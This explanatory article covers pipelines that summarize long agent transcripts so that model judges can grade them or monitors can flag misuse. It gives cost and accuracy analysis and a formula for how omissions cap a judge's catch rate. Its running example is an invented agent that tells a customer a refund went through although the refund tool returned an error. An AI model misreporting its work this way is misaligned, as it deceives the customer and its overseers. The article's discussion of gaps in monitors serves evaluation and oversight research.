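# Summarize-then-judge pipelines for long dialogues and tool logs

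## What a summarize-then-judge pipeline is and why it is used

A summarize-then-judge pipeline grades long records of what an AI system did. One language model, the summarizer, reads the record and writes a short account of it. A second model, the judge, reads only that account and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use these pipelines to grade long chatbot conversations and the runs of agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and using the results to choose its next step.

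The full record of a run is called its trajectory, or transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists its contents as the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, stores the same material as one ordered list of messages. The tool log is the part that holds the calls and outputs. Because the agent does not write the outputs, the tool log is often the only part of the record that can confirm or refute the agent's claims about its own work.

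The running example is an invented agent run. A customer asks an online shop for a refund, and the shop's agent works on the request for 60 steps. It finds the account and the order, reads the returns policy and asks the customer some questions. At step 41 it calls the refund tool, which returns an error. No later call fixes this, so the refund is never issued, but the agent's last message tells the customer that it has gone through. This is a false success, a run in which the agent reports completion although the task is incomplete, and the correct verdict is a fail. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an airline agent confirmed a $686 refund that the database had no record of.

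*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of a judge. The judge receives the item to assess, the criteria, a mode of assessment and sometimes a reference answer, and it returns a result, often with an explanation. In pointwise mode, it scores one item by itself; in pairwise mode, it picks the better of two; and in listwise mode, it ranks a set. Model judges have taken over much of this work from human raters, who are slow and expensive.

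In evaluation, the scores decide where an agent stands on a benchmark. In monitoring, they pick out runs for a person to look at. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes one such system, built at Anthropic to spot misuse of Claude. In training, the score becomes the reward, the number that reinforcement learning pushes the agent to increase, so a judge's mistakes can shape the agent itself. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that trained the same phone-operating agent four times and changed only the source of the reward. A rule-based checker with 94.6% accuracy produced an agent whose best success rate on the easy tasks was 54.6%. Three model judges, with accuracies of 92.2%, 88.8% and 88.8%, produced agents that reached 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9% respectively.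 These judges read a mechanically shortened record containing the agent's actions and a sample of its screenshots. Of the two judges with 88.8% accuracy, the one that more often passed failed runs produced the weaker agent, though this gap vanished at the final checkpoint on the full set of tasks.

### The pipeline in symbols

A summarizer C turns the trajectory T into a summary S = C(T), and a judge V reads the summary and returns the verdict V(S). Full-context judging skips the summary and computes V(T). *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) uses a slightly more general notation, V(O(T)), where O(T) is whatever version of the run the judge reads, such as a summary. The paper also allows for a judge that returns no usable verdict, a case worth distinguishing from a wrong verdict.

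If a failed run T and a successful run T′ have the same summary, so that C(T) = C(T′), even a more capable judge cannot tell them apart. It receives the same input for both, so it must give both the same verdict, or the same odds of each verdict if its answers vary at random. For example, if the summary of the refund run leaves out the error at step 41, it could also describe a run in which the refund went through.

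*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated the effect on a simulated customer-service desk. The record was cut mechanically, so the judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In all 151 pairs where the fault left the reply unchanged, the judge gave the faulty run and its clean original the same verdict. When the same 14-billion-parameter model was given the full transcript and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults of this kind and none of 100 clean runs.

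Two kinds of error can enter at C: omissions, where the summary leaves out something in the trajectory that matters to the verdict, and unsupported statements, which the trajectory contradicts or does not establish. Unsupported statements distinguish summarizing from the most similar method, cutting text, in which a program deletes parts of the record and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules to shrink the longest tool outputs until the record fits a size limit. Scoring each step separately also differs from summarizing, because the judge gives a verdict on every step without a summary of the whole trajectory.

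A model-written summary, by contrast, is new text. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), a model summarizes each coding agent log in four fields: the task's goal, the context the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path. A statistical method, rather than a judge, then uses these summaries to estimate benchmark scores, but the operation C is the same.

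### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose that a judge reads 1,000 runs, that 100 of them are faulty, and that the results look like this:

| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Acceptable runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, which is 70 out of 100 in the table, or 70%. Over-rejection is the share of acceptable runs that it flags, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. A false pass is a failed run that the judge scores as successful. If every faulty run in the table is a failed run, the table has 30 false passes. The refund run is also a false pass if the judge treats its last message as accurate.

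Papers use different terms for these quantities, and which result counts as positive can also differ. Mohammadi treats a flag as positive, so "recall" there is the catch rate and "false alarms" are over-rejection. Wang, Gu and colleagues treat success as positive, so their "false positive" is a false pass.

A judge's catch rate means little without its over-rejection rate. In Mohammadi's test, an 8-billion-parameter model that read full transcripts caught 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 clean runs. Paired discrimination accounts for both rates by subtracting the flag rate on matching runs without the fault from the flag rate on faulty runs. For this model it was −0.012, which is effectively zero.

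The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on the share of faulty runs in the traffic. On a test set in which three out of four runs were faulty, the larger model that read only the request and reply caught 61% of faults and flagged 33% of clean runs. If only 5% of real traffic were faulty, about 9% of its flags would be correct, and a human reviewer would spend most of their time on clean runs.

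### Why pipelines summarize

The idea is older than tool-using agents. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models at OpenAI to summarize whole novels. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Human raters would also have had to read a whole novel before judging its summary, which the researchers estimated would make each item of training data more than 50 times as expensive. So they split the book into chunks, had the model summarize each chunk, then joined the summaries and summarized those in turn until only one remained. Raters compared candidate summaries from a single step of this process, and after the first round the source text they used was itself made of summaries. This let them give feedback quickly without having read the book. The final summaries contained important events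 but often left out important details. The present pipeline is close to this method, with a trajectory in place of the novel and a model in place of the rater.

Models now accept far more than 2,048 tokens, but the records have also grown, and some judges still have short windows. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 "decision models", inexpensive judges that return probabilities over fixed answers without writing text. Two of them had 32,000-token windows and could not process most of the test items at or above that length. A monitor that looks for patterns across many runs reaches the limit sooner because it needs all of those runs in its window at once.

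A second reason is that summarizing can save money. Let p_C and p_V be the prices per token of reading with the summarizer and the judge, and let |T| and |S| be the lengths of the trajectory and the summary. Full-context judging costs p_V·|T|. The pipeline costs p_C·|T| + p_V·|S|, plus the price of writing the summary, because the summarizer still has to read the whole trajectory. If one model does both jobs and gives one verdict per run, the pipeline is more expensive. It saves money when the summarizer is much cheaper than the judge, or when several verdicts draw on one summary. For example, if one model gives two separate verdicts on a 100,000-token run, it reads 200,000 tokens when it judges the full run each time, and 101,000 when it first writes a 500-token summary and judges from that.

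Prices differ enough between models that the first condition often holds. In Subramanian's tests, 1,000 judgments on a benchmark of short answers cost $0.29 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $13.33 with Claude Opus 5.5 when Opus reasoned before answering.

Judges tend to get worse as their input gets longer, and this is the reason for summarizing first that bears most directly on the quality of verdicts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on agent runs in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of runs in which two agents had the same task and the same tools and one did better. Evaluators must pick the better run from the raw transcripts. The best evaluator averaged 69.96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse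 than chance. Accuracy fell the most for language models that read both transcripts side by side. It declined more evenly for reward models, which score one transcript at a time.

The collapse is real, but it is weaker evidence about single runs than it seems. No run in the benchmark is longer than 29,622 tokens, so any input of more than 32,000 must combine two long runs. Average lengths are between about 1,200 and 6,600 tokens per run, so there cannot be many such pairs. The number of turns does not explain the drop either, since the language-model judges scored 65.8% on runs of more than 30 turns and 60.2% on runs of one to five.

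Other tests also show accuracy falling on longer inputs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has models label each step of a tool-using run and find the first error. On the longest quarter of its runs, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points on the step labels and by 10.8 to 21.7 points on the first error. A judge has to do the second task when the verdict depends on step 41. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar decline on long documents. Jev, one of the decision models, was 93.5% accurate at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% accurate at around 20,000. All three models in that comparison made least use of evidence near the middle of the input. Finding the right passage may not be enough, since *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on trimming the histories of coding agents, cites work in which longer inputs lowered performance even with perfect retrieval.

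Stronger models may lose less accuracy on long inputs. On a benchmark of long inputs, mostly documents rather than agent runs, Subramanian found no clear decline for GPT-5.6 without reasoning: 83.1% at 4,000 tokens, 72.9% at 16,000, 80.5% at 32,000 and 88.9% at 64,000. Haiku 5.5 held steady up to 16,000 tokens, then fell from 75.0% to 58.5% at 32,000. The samples are small, with only nine items at the greatest length, but they suggest that the accuracy argument for summarizing is strongest for cheap judges, which a team would also choose for grading runs in bulk.

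These results all show that V(T) gets worse as T gets longer, but none shows that V(C(T)) is better. The summarizer has to read the long transcript too. A model that would miss the failed refund call while judging 60 steps may miss it just as easily while summarizing them, and the judge then can't detect it from the summary. Summarizing the transcript in short pieces, as Wu and colleagues did with novels, shortens each input, but the joined summaries still have to be compressed again, which could also drop the error message.

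## How the summarizer turns a transcript into a record for the judge

The developer decides which parts of the trajectory the summarizer reads, how it handles a trajectory too long to read at once, what form its output takes, and whether its prompt includes the judge's question. When the judge reads only the summary, each of these decisions affects whether the error at step 41 of the refund run reaches the judge. Some of the published prompts below produce notes for an agent's memory or a statistical model rather than for a judge, but designing them involved the same decisions.

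### What the summarizer reads

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, a system that checks the work of agents operating a computer or phone through its screen. A summarizer first reduces the run to one sentence per step. It reads what the agent wrote and did at each step, but sees no screenshots. Its prompt tells it to keep the agent's observations of the screen and descriptions of its next action, and to drop the agent's plans, which may contain mistaken reasoning. A second model, the verifier, starts from the task, this summary and the final screenshot, and can then open earlier screenshots or inspect the device itself.

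In the paper's example, an agent has to install Spotify. It writes that it sees a notification about software updates, explains which installation route is easiest, and presses Ctrl+Alt+T. The summary includes the notification and describes the agent as opening a terminal with that hotkey. It leaves out the agent's plan, as intended. But the step contains only a key press, and the evidence that a terminal opened would be in the next screenshot, which the summarizer does not read. The notification also comes from the agent's own report.

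On the refund run, this prompt would probably keep the error at step 41 if the agent wrote at step 42 that the refund tool had returned an error. If the agent carried on without mentioning it, the error would not appear in the agent's text or actions, so it would never reach the summarizer. But the paper counts "error diagnosis" as part of planning, so a remark that the refund had failed and needed another attempt might be removed along with the plans.

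Cui and colleagues tested the verifier with and without the summary on 361 desktop tasks. Removing the summary lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 82.8% on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 85.0% to 82.8% on runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. The drop was about one run for the first agent and eight for the second. They attribute the larger drop to the weaker agent's reasoning, which contains more errors for the summary to filter out. The verifier could inspect the machine in both conditions, so the result is weak evidence about a judge that has only the summary.

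Results from two other judges in the same paper suggest that the agent's text helps the judge when the agent is good. Both judges read a mechanically shortened record, the screenshots from the last 15 steps, and one also read the agent's actions and text. Adding the actions and text raised accuracy against human verdicts from 83.7% to 84.7% on the stronger agent's runs and lowered it from 86.7% to 85.3% on the weaker agent's.

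A summarizer can also read evidence that the agent did not write. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for phone-operating agents, uses a model to compare the screenshots from before and after each action. The model also reads the action and the agent's reason for it, then writes a note of fewer than 100 words on whether the step worked. The prompt tells the model to be critical, since the action or the reason may be wrong, but to assume that actions which leave the screen unchanged, such as waiting or replying to the user, worked as expected. That assumption does little harm in these notes, which serve as the agent's own history. It would be risky in a record for a judge, because the refund agent's false last message is this kind of action.

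For coding runs, the summarizer in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* receives the task description and a list of action steps that a program has extracted from the log. It also receives the agent's submitted patch (its set of code changes) and the benchmark's reference patch. The reference patch helps the summarizer describe the relevant files and interfaces consistently across agents. It also shows where the agent's solution differs from the accepted one, and only an instruction in the prompt keeps the summarizer from judging the agent's solution by that difference.

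### Getting through a long transcript

In the simplest method, the summarizer reads the whole trajectory and writes the summary in one pass. If the trajectory does not fit in its context window, the summarizer has to work in pieces. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book summaries, describes two ways to do this, both of which begin by splitting the text into chunks c₁, c₂, …, cₙ that are each shorter than the window.

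To produce a running summary, which the paper calls incremental updating, the model summarizes the first chunk as g₁. It then reads g₁ with the second chunk and writes an updated summary g₂, continuing this way through the last chunk. Each update is gᵢ = U(gᵢ₋₁, cᵢ), where cᵢ is the i-th chunk, U is the model with its updating prompt, and gₙ is the final summary.

Hierarchical merging, which Wu and colleagues used on novels, summarizes each chunk separately, then merges the summaries until only one remains. Each merge takes as many neighboring summaries as fit in the window, along with the preceding summary at the same level, if there is one, as context.

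Running summaries lose early details more often than recent ones, while hierarchical merging loses both at about the same rate. Suppose that the refund run is split into six chunks of ten steps, and that the agent reads the returns policy at step 5 and makes the error at step 41. In a running summary, the policy enters at g₁ and goes through five updates, while the error enters at g₅ and goes through only one. In hierarchical merging with three summaries per merge, both details enter in a chunk summary and go through two merges. If each round of writing, including the first, keeps a detail with probability 0.95, independently of the other rounds, the running summary keeps the policy 74% of the time and the error 90% of the time. Hierarchical merging keeps each of them 86% of the time. The running summary's disadvantage for early details grows with the length of the run, because a detail from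 the first of n chunks goes through n − 1 updates, but only about log_b n merges if each merge combines b summaries.

A weakness of hierarchical merging is that the model summarizes later chunks without having seen earlier ones. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models* (2024), which uses both methods to profile characters in novels, warns that this can lead to misreadings. For example, a chunk that covers steps 41 to 50 of the refund run may not contain the customer's request. Giving the summarizer the task instruction with every chunk would fill that gap, but would not restore other lost context.

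*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) reports that plain merging produces unfaithful summaries even with the strongest models. The paper's method adds source material to the merging step, which can be key sentences, passages retrieved using the first summaries as queries, or passages that the summaries cite. With Llama 3.1 models, these additions made summaries more faithful. Retrieval depends on what the first summaries contain, so it seems better suited to correcting garbled details than to recovering missing ones.

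In *Don't Scroll Back*, Min and Song (2026) compared these methods on 900 short windows from 35 long conversations. Each window came after 7,000 to 160,000 tokens of dialogue, and a model had to summarize it using at most 1,024 tokens of notes on what came before. As notes, running summaries supplied 35.8% of the facts missing from the window, such as who a pronoun referred to or why a group had made a decision, and hierarchical summaries supplied 32.1%. Hierarchical merging was also the slowest method they timed.

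The small models in this test summarized a window worse when they were also given the full earlier dialogue. Their summaries covered 39% of the window's important content when the history was under 32,000 tokens and 13% when it was over 64,000, compared with 70% and 65% when they were given no history. Larger models would probably do better, but a team that summarizes to save money will be tempted to use a small one.

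### Prose, fields or numbered steps

When the summary is free prose, the summarizer chooses what to mention. Fixed fields limit that choice, and an empty field is easy to notice. Numbered steps limit it further. VAGEN's prompt requires one sentence for every step, so a program could check that a 60-step run has 60 sentences. This guarantees a sentence about step 41, although it might record only that the agent called the refund tool. A step-by-step summary also grows with the run, while a set of fields can stay at a few hundred tokens.

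The forms can also be combined. *GENMEM* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores lessons from past agent runs for later agents to reuse. Its prompt for summarizing a single run specifies nine fields, one of which must be a numbered list of steps rather than a one-line abstract.

### Whether the summarizer knows the judge's question

A question-blind summarizer C receives only the trajectory T, so the summary is S = C(T). A question-aware one also receives the judge's question or rubric q, so S = C(T, q). *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses both kinds for books. Its general summaries are made by merging or updating, and its question-aware summaries answer a separate query for each aspect of the story.

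If the summarizer of the refund run is given the question "Was the refund issued?", it can look specifically for the result of the refund call. If the question is whether the agent was polite, it can reasonably leave the error out. A summarizer that isn't given the question has to select details without that guidance. It may leave out the error even when the judge needs it, because an ordinary account of a customer-service run covers the request, the order and the final reply.

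Min and Song's experiment suggests how much it helps to know what to look for. Their method first lists what the current window leaves unexplained, then searches the earlier dialogue for it. Within the same limit of 1,024 tokens, its notes supplied 69.8% of the missing facts, about twice as many as either kind of summary. Some of that gain comes from keeping the original wording, since copying the most recent turns supplied 41.3%, more than the summaries did. The best ordinary search, which used the whole window as its query, supplied 54.1%. When they used that kind of query in their own method, its score fell from about 70% to 60%, so searching for the specific gaps added about ten points. The experiment involved neither agent runs nor a judge. But a judge's question is usually known in advance, so the summarizer has an easier job because it doesn't have to work out what is missing.

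Question-aware summaries are harder to reuse. If each of k questions needs its own summary, the summarizer reads the transcript k times, and the reading cost rises from p_C·|T| to k·p_C·|T|. Putting all the questions into one prompt avoids this but makes the summary longer. A question added later still requires rereading the transcript.

A summarizer given a narrow question can also leave out faults that nobody thought to ask about. If the refund agent had revealed another customer's address, a summarizer looking only for the refund might not mention it. This matters for monitoring systems because their developers do not know every kind of misuse in advance.

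### Anthropic's hierarchical summarization

In October 2024, Anthropic launched computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm defrauding advertisers. A classifier that scores each interaction separately may be unable to distinguish the two, so the system that Sumers and colleagues published in February 2025 summarizes in two stages.

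In the first stage, a model reads a single interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and reduces it to a few hundred tokens of text. The summary has a fixed structure covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic has withheld the exact prompt to make the summarizer harder to attack. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and reports what kinds of use they show and what harm might result. This stage looks for patterns across separate interactions, unlike hierarchical merging, which has a similar name but summarizes one long text.

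The prompt also defines tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the summarizer assigns a tier. The same model therefore summarizes and makes a first judgment, and people review what it flags. The prompt is question-aware, but it also tells the model to flag plainly harmful use that the definitions do not cover, which is how the system caught attempts to buy components for explosives. The second-stage report cites representative interactions, which reviewers can open.

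Anthropic's Safeguards team checked first-stage summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), a 2024 model, against the original interactions. Some interactions came from real use and others from staff deliberately testing the system. Raters answered "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" to whether each summary was accurate, meaning free of invented content, and whether it was complete. A rating of "Mostly" or better counted as good enough for deciding about harm, and 96% of the summaries met that standard for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

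These are good scores for harm review, but they do not show that such summaries are good enough for grading an agent's work. A rater looking for misuse would probably not mark down a summary of the refund run for leaving out the error, since the customer's request was harmless either way. A "Mostly" rating also allows minor deficiencies, and a detail that is minor in a harm review can determine whether the agent did its task correctly. Newer models probably write better summaries, but the runs they summarize have also become longer.

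Even for harm review, the percentages depend on the mix of cases. If 1% of interactions involved something harmful and the summaries left out every instance, 99% of the summaries could still be complete. The deliberate tests probably made harmful cases more common than that in Anthropic's sample, but the post gives neither their share nor the sample size. It also does not compare verdicts based on summaries with those based on the full interactions.

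The second-stage reports were harder to rate because they draw broader conclusions. Reviewers read the report first. If they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable but give no figures. They also tuned the harm classification against the reviewers' judgments. This procedure is much better at catching false alarms than missed harm, because reviewers had no reason to read the original prompts if a report wrongly made a user look harmless.

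### Separating description from verdict

Some summarizers are prompted to give a verdict as well as a description. In *What and When to Distill* (2026), a model reads an agent's run and writes a short critique that helps to train another model. The critique must state in its first sentence whether the run succeeded or failed, then explain what went right or wrong and end with the most useful lesson. That suits training, but a judge reading such a summary would not be giving an independent verdict. If the summarizer accepted the refund agent's last message as true, the judge would first read that the run had succeeded, followed by an explanation of why. The prompt also has no option for an unclear outcome.

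The prompt for coding runs, by contrast, has four descriptive fields and instructs the summarizer to report observable actions without inferring whether they were correct. The judge can then reach its own verdict, if the description contains the information the verdict depends on.

In the coding study, the summaries contained little sign of the outcome. The researchers converted each summary into a vector and measured the distances between the vectors for different agents' runs on the same task. If the summaries reflected success and failure, a passed run and a failed run should be further apart than two runs with the same outcome. The average distance was 0.143 between two passed runs, 0.163 between two failed runs and 0.158 between one of each. The mixed pairs were only 0.005 further apart than the average of the other two figures. For the submitted patches, the same difference was 0.033.

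A judge might still see a difference that this measure misses, because one word, such as "error", may barely change a vector, and the field for the task's goal is much the same for every run on a task. The summaries also served their purpose, which was to help choose which tasks to test. When the researchers stopped using them for this, the average error in the estimated benchmark scores rose from 0.041 to 0.054. But a summary can be informative about how an agent worked and still be nearly the same for a failed run as for a successful one, which is close to the case where C(T) = C(T′).

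Jiang and colleagues keep the outcome but record it separately from the evidence. Their system labels a run as a success, a failure or unverified, and describes the decisive steps, the supporting evidence and any gaps in a separate text. A correct answer with no visible work can count as a success with weak evidence. For interactive tasks, a success needs a signal from the environment, not just the agent's claim. They also instruct the summarizer not to invent tools, sources, calculations or evidence. The labels rely on a reference answer or on feedback from the environment. A judging pipeline often has neither, because it is trying to determine the outcome itself, so many of its runs would have to start as unverified.

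### The refund run in two formats

The coding prompt might produce the following summary of the refund run, if "edits" is stretched to include any action meant to change something outside the conversation:

| Field | Summary |
|---|---|
| Task Goal | The customer wants a refund for an order. |
| Context Explored | The agent found the account and the order, read the returns policy and asked the customer some questions. |
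| Edits Executed | The agent called the refund tool. |
| Path Overview | The agent identified the order, checked the policy, called the refund tool and told the customer that the refund had gone through. |

The table is accurate, and the summarizer followed the instruction not to infer correctness. But the table omits the tool error, so it would be equally accurate for a run in which the customer got the money. A careful summarizer could have included the error without judging the run, because a tool's output is an observable event. The table has no field for it, though, and a judge that read this summary would probably pass the run.

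GENMEM's prompt might produce this, leaving out the field for the run's identifier:

| Field | Summary |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Unverified. |
| Prediction | The agent told the customer that the refund had gone through. |
| Trajectory summary | 1. Found the account and the order. 2. Read the returns policy. 3. Asked the customer some questions. 4. Called the refund tool at step 41 and received an error. 5. Told the customer that the refund had gone through. |
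| Decisive steps | The refund call at step 41. |
| Evidence or calculation | The refund tool returned an error. No later tool output shows a refund. |
| Success signal | No verified success. |
| Failure signal | The last message conflicts with the result of the refund call. |
| Low-evidence notes | Only the agent's own message supports the claim that the refund went through. |

This version keeps the call, its result and the agent's claim, so the judge can see that they conflict. It is also several times as long, and the failure signal is close to a verdict, which the judge may repeat. The summarizer may also fill in the fields incorrectly. If it missed the error, it could write under "success signal" that the agent had confirmed the refund, and the judge would then receive the agent's false claim as evidence.

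A compromise between the two formats may work better for a judge than either one. It would keep the rule against inferring correctness and add a field for what each important tool call returned. For the refund run, that field would need only one line: the refund call at step 41 returned an error, and no later call succeeded.

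## Errors that the summary leaves out

Even a better judge cannot catch an error that the summary leaves out, so how much accuracy a pipeline loses depends mostly on how often its summaries omit errors.

### How omissions limit the catch rate

Take a set of faulty runs, each with a clean counterpart that differs only in the fault. Let p be the probability that the error survives summarizing, c the judge's catch rate on summaries that contain the error, and f its flag rate on summaries of the clean counterparts. If the error survives, the judge flags the run with probability c. If it drops out, the faulty run has the same summary as its clean counterpart, so the judge flags it with probability f. Together, the two cases give

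catch rate = p·c + (1 − p)·f

Subtracting f, the flag rate on the clean counterparts, gives

paired discrimination = p·c + (1 − p)·f − f = p·(c − f)

Suppose that a summary of a faulty run contains the error with probability p = 0.7, and that the judge flags a summary with probability c = 0.9 if it contains an error and f = 0.05 if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 faulty runs, 700 summaries contain the error and the judge flags 630 of them. It also flags 15 of the other 300, but only through its 5% false-alarm rate. The catch rate is therefore 0.645, and the paired discrimination, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.595.

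With a perfect judge (c = 1 and f = 0), the catch rate and discrimination would both rise only to 0.7. Keeping the original judge but improving the summarizer until p = 0.9 would raise discrimination to 0.765. At p = 0.7, a judge with c = 0.95 and f = 0.5 has a catch rate of 0.815, higher than the original judge's, but its discrimination is only 0.315.

The formula assumes that the judge reads only the summary and that an error either survives or disappears. A vague mention, such as "there was a problem with a tool", can count as survival with a lower c. The formula also assumes that a summary without the error looks to the judge like a clean run's summary. This can fail if the rest of the run shows signs of trouble, such as a customer asking where the money is. If the judge flags such summaries at a higher rate g, discrimination rises by (1 − p)·(g − f). The rate f may also vary between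 tasks. The catch rate then depends on f for the tasks whose errors the summary omits, while discrimination depends on f for the tasks whose errors survive. The formula does not account for invented statements, which can make a faulty run look clean.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats a related problem as a game in which an algorithm reduces an agent's history to a message of limited length, and a player must answer a question from that message alone. The paper connects this game to communication complexity, the study of how many bits one party must send another to settle a question. In a standard result from that field, a sender holds n independent yes-or-no facts and does not know which one the receiver will need. For the receiver to answer reliably, the message must grow in proportion to n.

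Even for a question-blind summary, n can be small. Recording whether each of 60 steps succeeded takes 60 bits, and a summary of a few hundred tokens has room for far more. A summary that leaves out the failure at step 41 therefore had room for it, but the summarizer used the space for something else. Space becomes a limit when the judge might need any amount, name or date from any tool output.

### The trajectory-judge study

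Mohammadi measured what happens when p is zero. In the simulated support desk, a script plays the agent and follows a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the authorized amount or escalate the case, and reply. These runs are correct by construction. A program then makes one change to a run and replays the tool calls so that the simulated desk produces the outputs. The refund tool pays out even if the agent skipped the eligibility check, so a faulty run can end with the right refund. The test set has 400 runs, with 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six faults.

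The same 14-billion-parameter model judged the runs twice. As the reply-only judge, it saw only the request and the final reply. As the step judge, it saw the full transcript and was told to check every step. The reply-only view is an extreme case of a mechanically shortened record, not a model-written summary. The table shows the catch rates, with paired discrimination in parentheses.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
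|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds more than the authorized amount | No | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
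| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The reply-only judge appears to catch 76% of the refunds for the wrong amount, even though nothing in its input reveals them. It often flags certain kinds of reply, whether or not the run contains a fault. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 with a full refund, 10 of 17 with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 in which the shop had already refunded the order, but none of the 50 that ended in escalation for other reasons. Paying the wrong amount and skipping the eligibility check can happen only where a refund is due, so those faults occur in runs whose replies the judge often flags anyway. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on newer software, the catch rates on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination was still zero.

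Of the 251 faulty runs that Mohammadi could pair with a judged clean run, 100 had a fault that changed the reply, so p = 0.398. On those 100 runs, c − f averaged 0.41. The formula therefore gives 0.398 × 0.41 = 0.163, which matches the overall paired discrimination that Mohammadi reports for the judge.

Even when faults are sorted by their consequences, the reply-only judge's flag rates overstate its ability to find the serious ones. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of those that did not, but 55 of its 105 flags on runs with a wrong outcome fell on runs whose reply had not changed. Measured against clean counterparts, its discrimination was +0.393 on faults with a wrong outcome and +0.048 on the rest, and all of that discrimination came from the two faults that change the reply.

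The judge needed to see the evidence, but that was not always enough. When Mohammadi gave the model the full transcript but asked only whether the reply was good, discrimination on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when the model had to check each step. It still flagged all 100 refunds with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs with the repeated order lookup. The invented promises show the problem more clearly, because both judges could read them. The step judge flagged one of the four invented sentences all 8 times it appeared, but the other three only once in 42 runs. Here p is 1 and c is low, so a better summarizer would not help.

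These results come from small models, one environment and artificial faults. When Mohammadi had a model play the agent in 60 runs, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped early, a fault that is visible in the reply. In a rerun, the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the other 47, while the step judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. The reply-only judge was no worse at telling the faulty runs from the others, though the sample is tiny and the checker cannot detect two of the six faults. How much a shortened record impairs judging depends on which faults an agent actually makes.

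### Errors that are easy to drop

A skipped check leaves no event to summarize. Suppose a summary lists the agent verifying the customer, reading the policy and issuing the refund. The judge can detect that the agent skipped the eligibility check only if it has access to the procedure requiring the check and the summary reliably lists every check. A summary of a run that included the check might also omit it as routine, and the two summaries would then match without either containing a false statement.

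A summary can also hide errors of order. "The agent checked eligibility and issued the refund" is true even if the agent issued the refund first. Summarizers sometimes get the order wrong too. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* reports that raters found events in the wrong sequence in 2 of 31 summaries. Numbering the steps makes their order explicit, but the summarizer can still put them in the wrong order.

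When a call fails and a retry succeeds, the failure looks unimportant by the end of the run, so a summarizer may report only the success. But if a refund call timed out after the money had left, the retry paid the customer twice. A summary can also hide a small error in a value. "The agent issued the refund" could describe either the authorized payment of €90 or a mistaken payment of €100.

The best measurements concern instructions that a user gives once. They come from compaction, in which an agent near its context limit replaces its history with a summary and continues working. These summaries are written for the agent rather than for a judge. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), coding agents received three rules at the start of a task. Although the summarizing prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73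 rules per compaction, and all three in 80% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 and never lost all three. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule did not return.

Summaries preserved real users' instructions better, keeping about 81% of the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 coding sessions. They dropped instructions about how to work or what not to do roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This is a problem for judging because an agent can often recover a description of the product from its own files, but a rule such as "ask me before you delete anything" may exist only in the conversation.

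To recognize a broken rule, the judge needs both the rule and the action that broke it. If the summary keeps the rule 81% of the time and the action 90% of the time, independently, it contains both only 73% of the time. Giving the judge the user's messages word for word would preserve any rules stated in them, and these messages are usually shorter than tool outputs.

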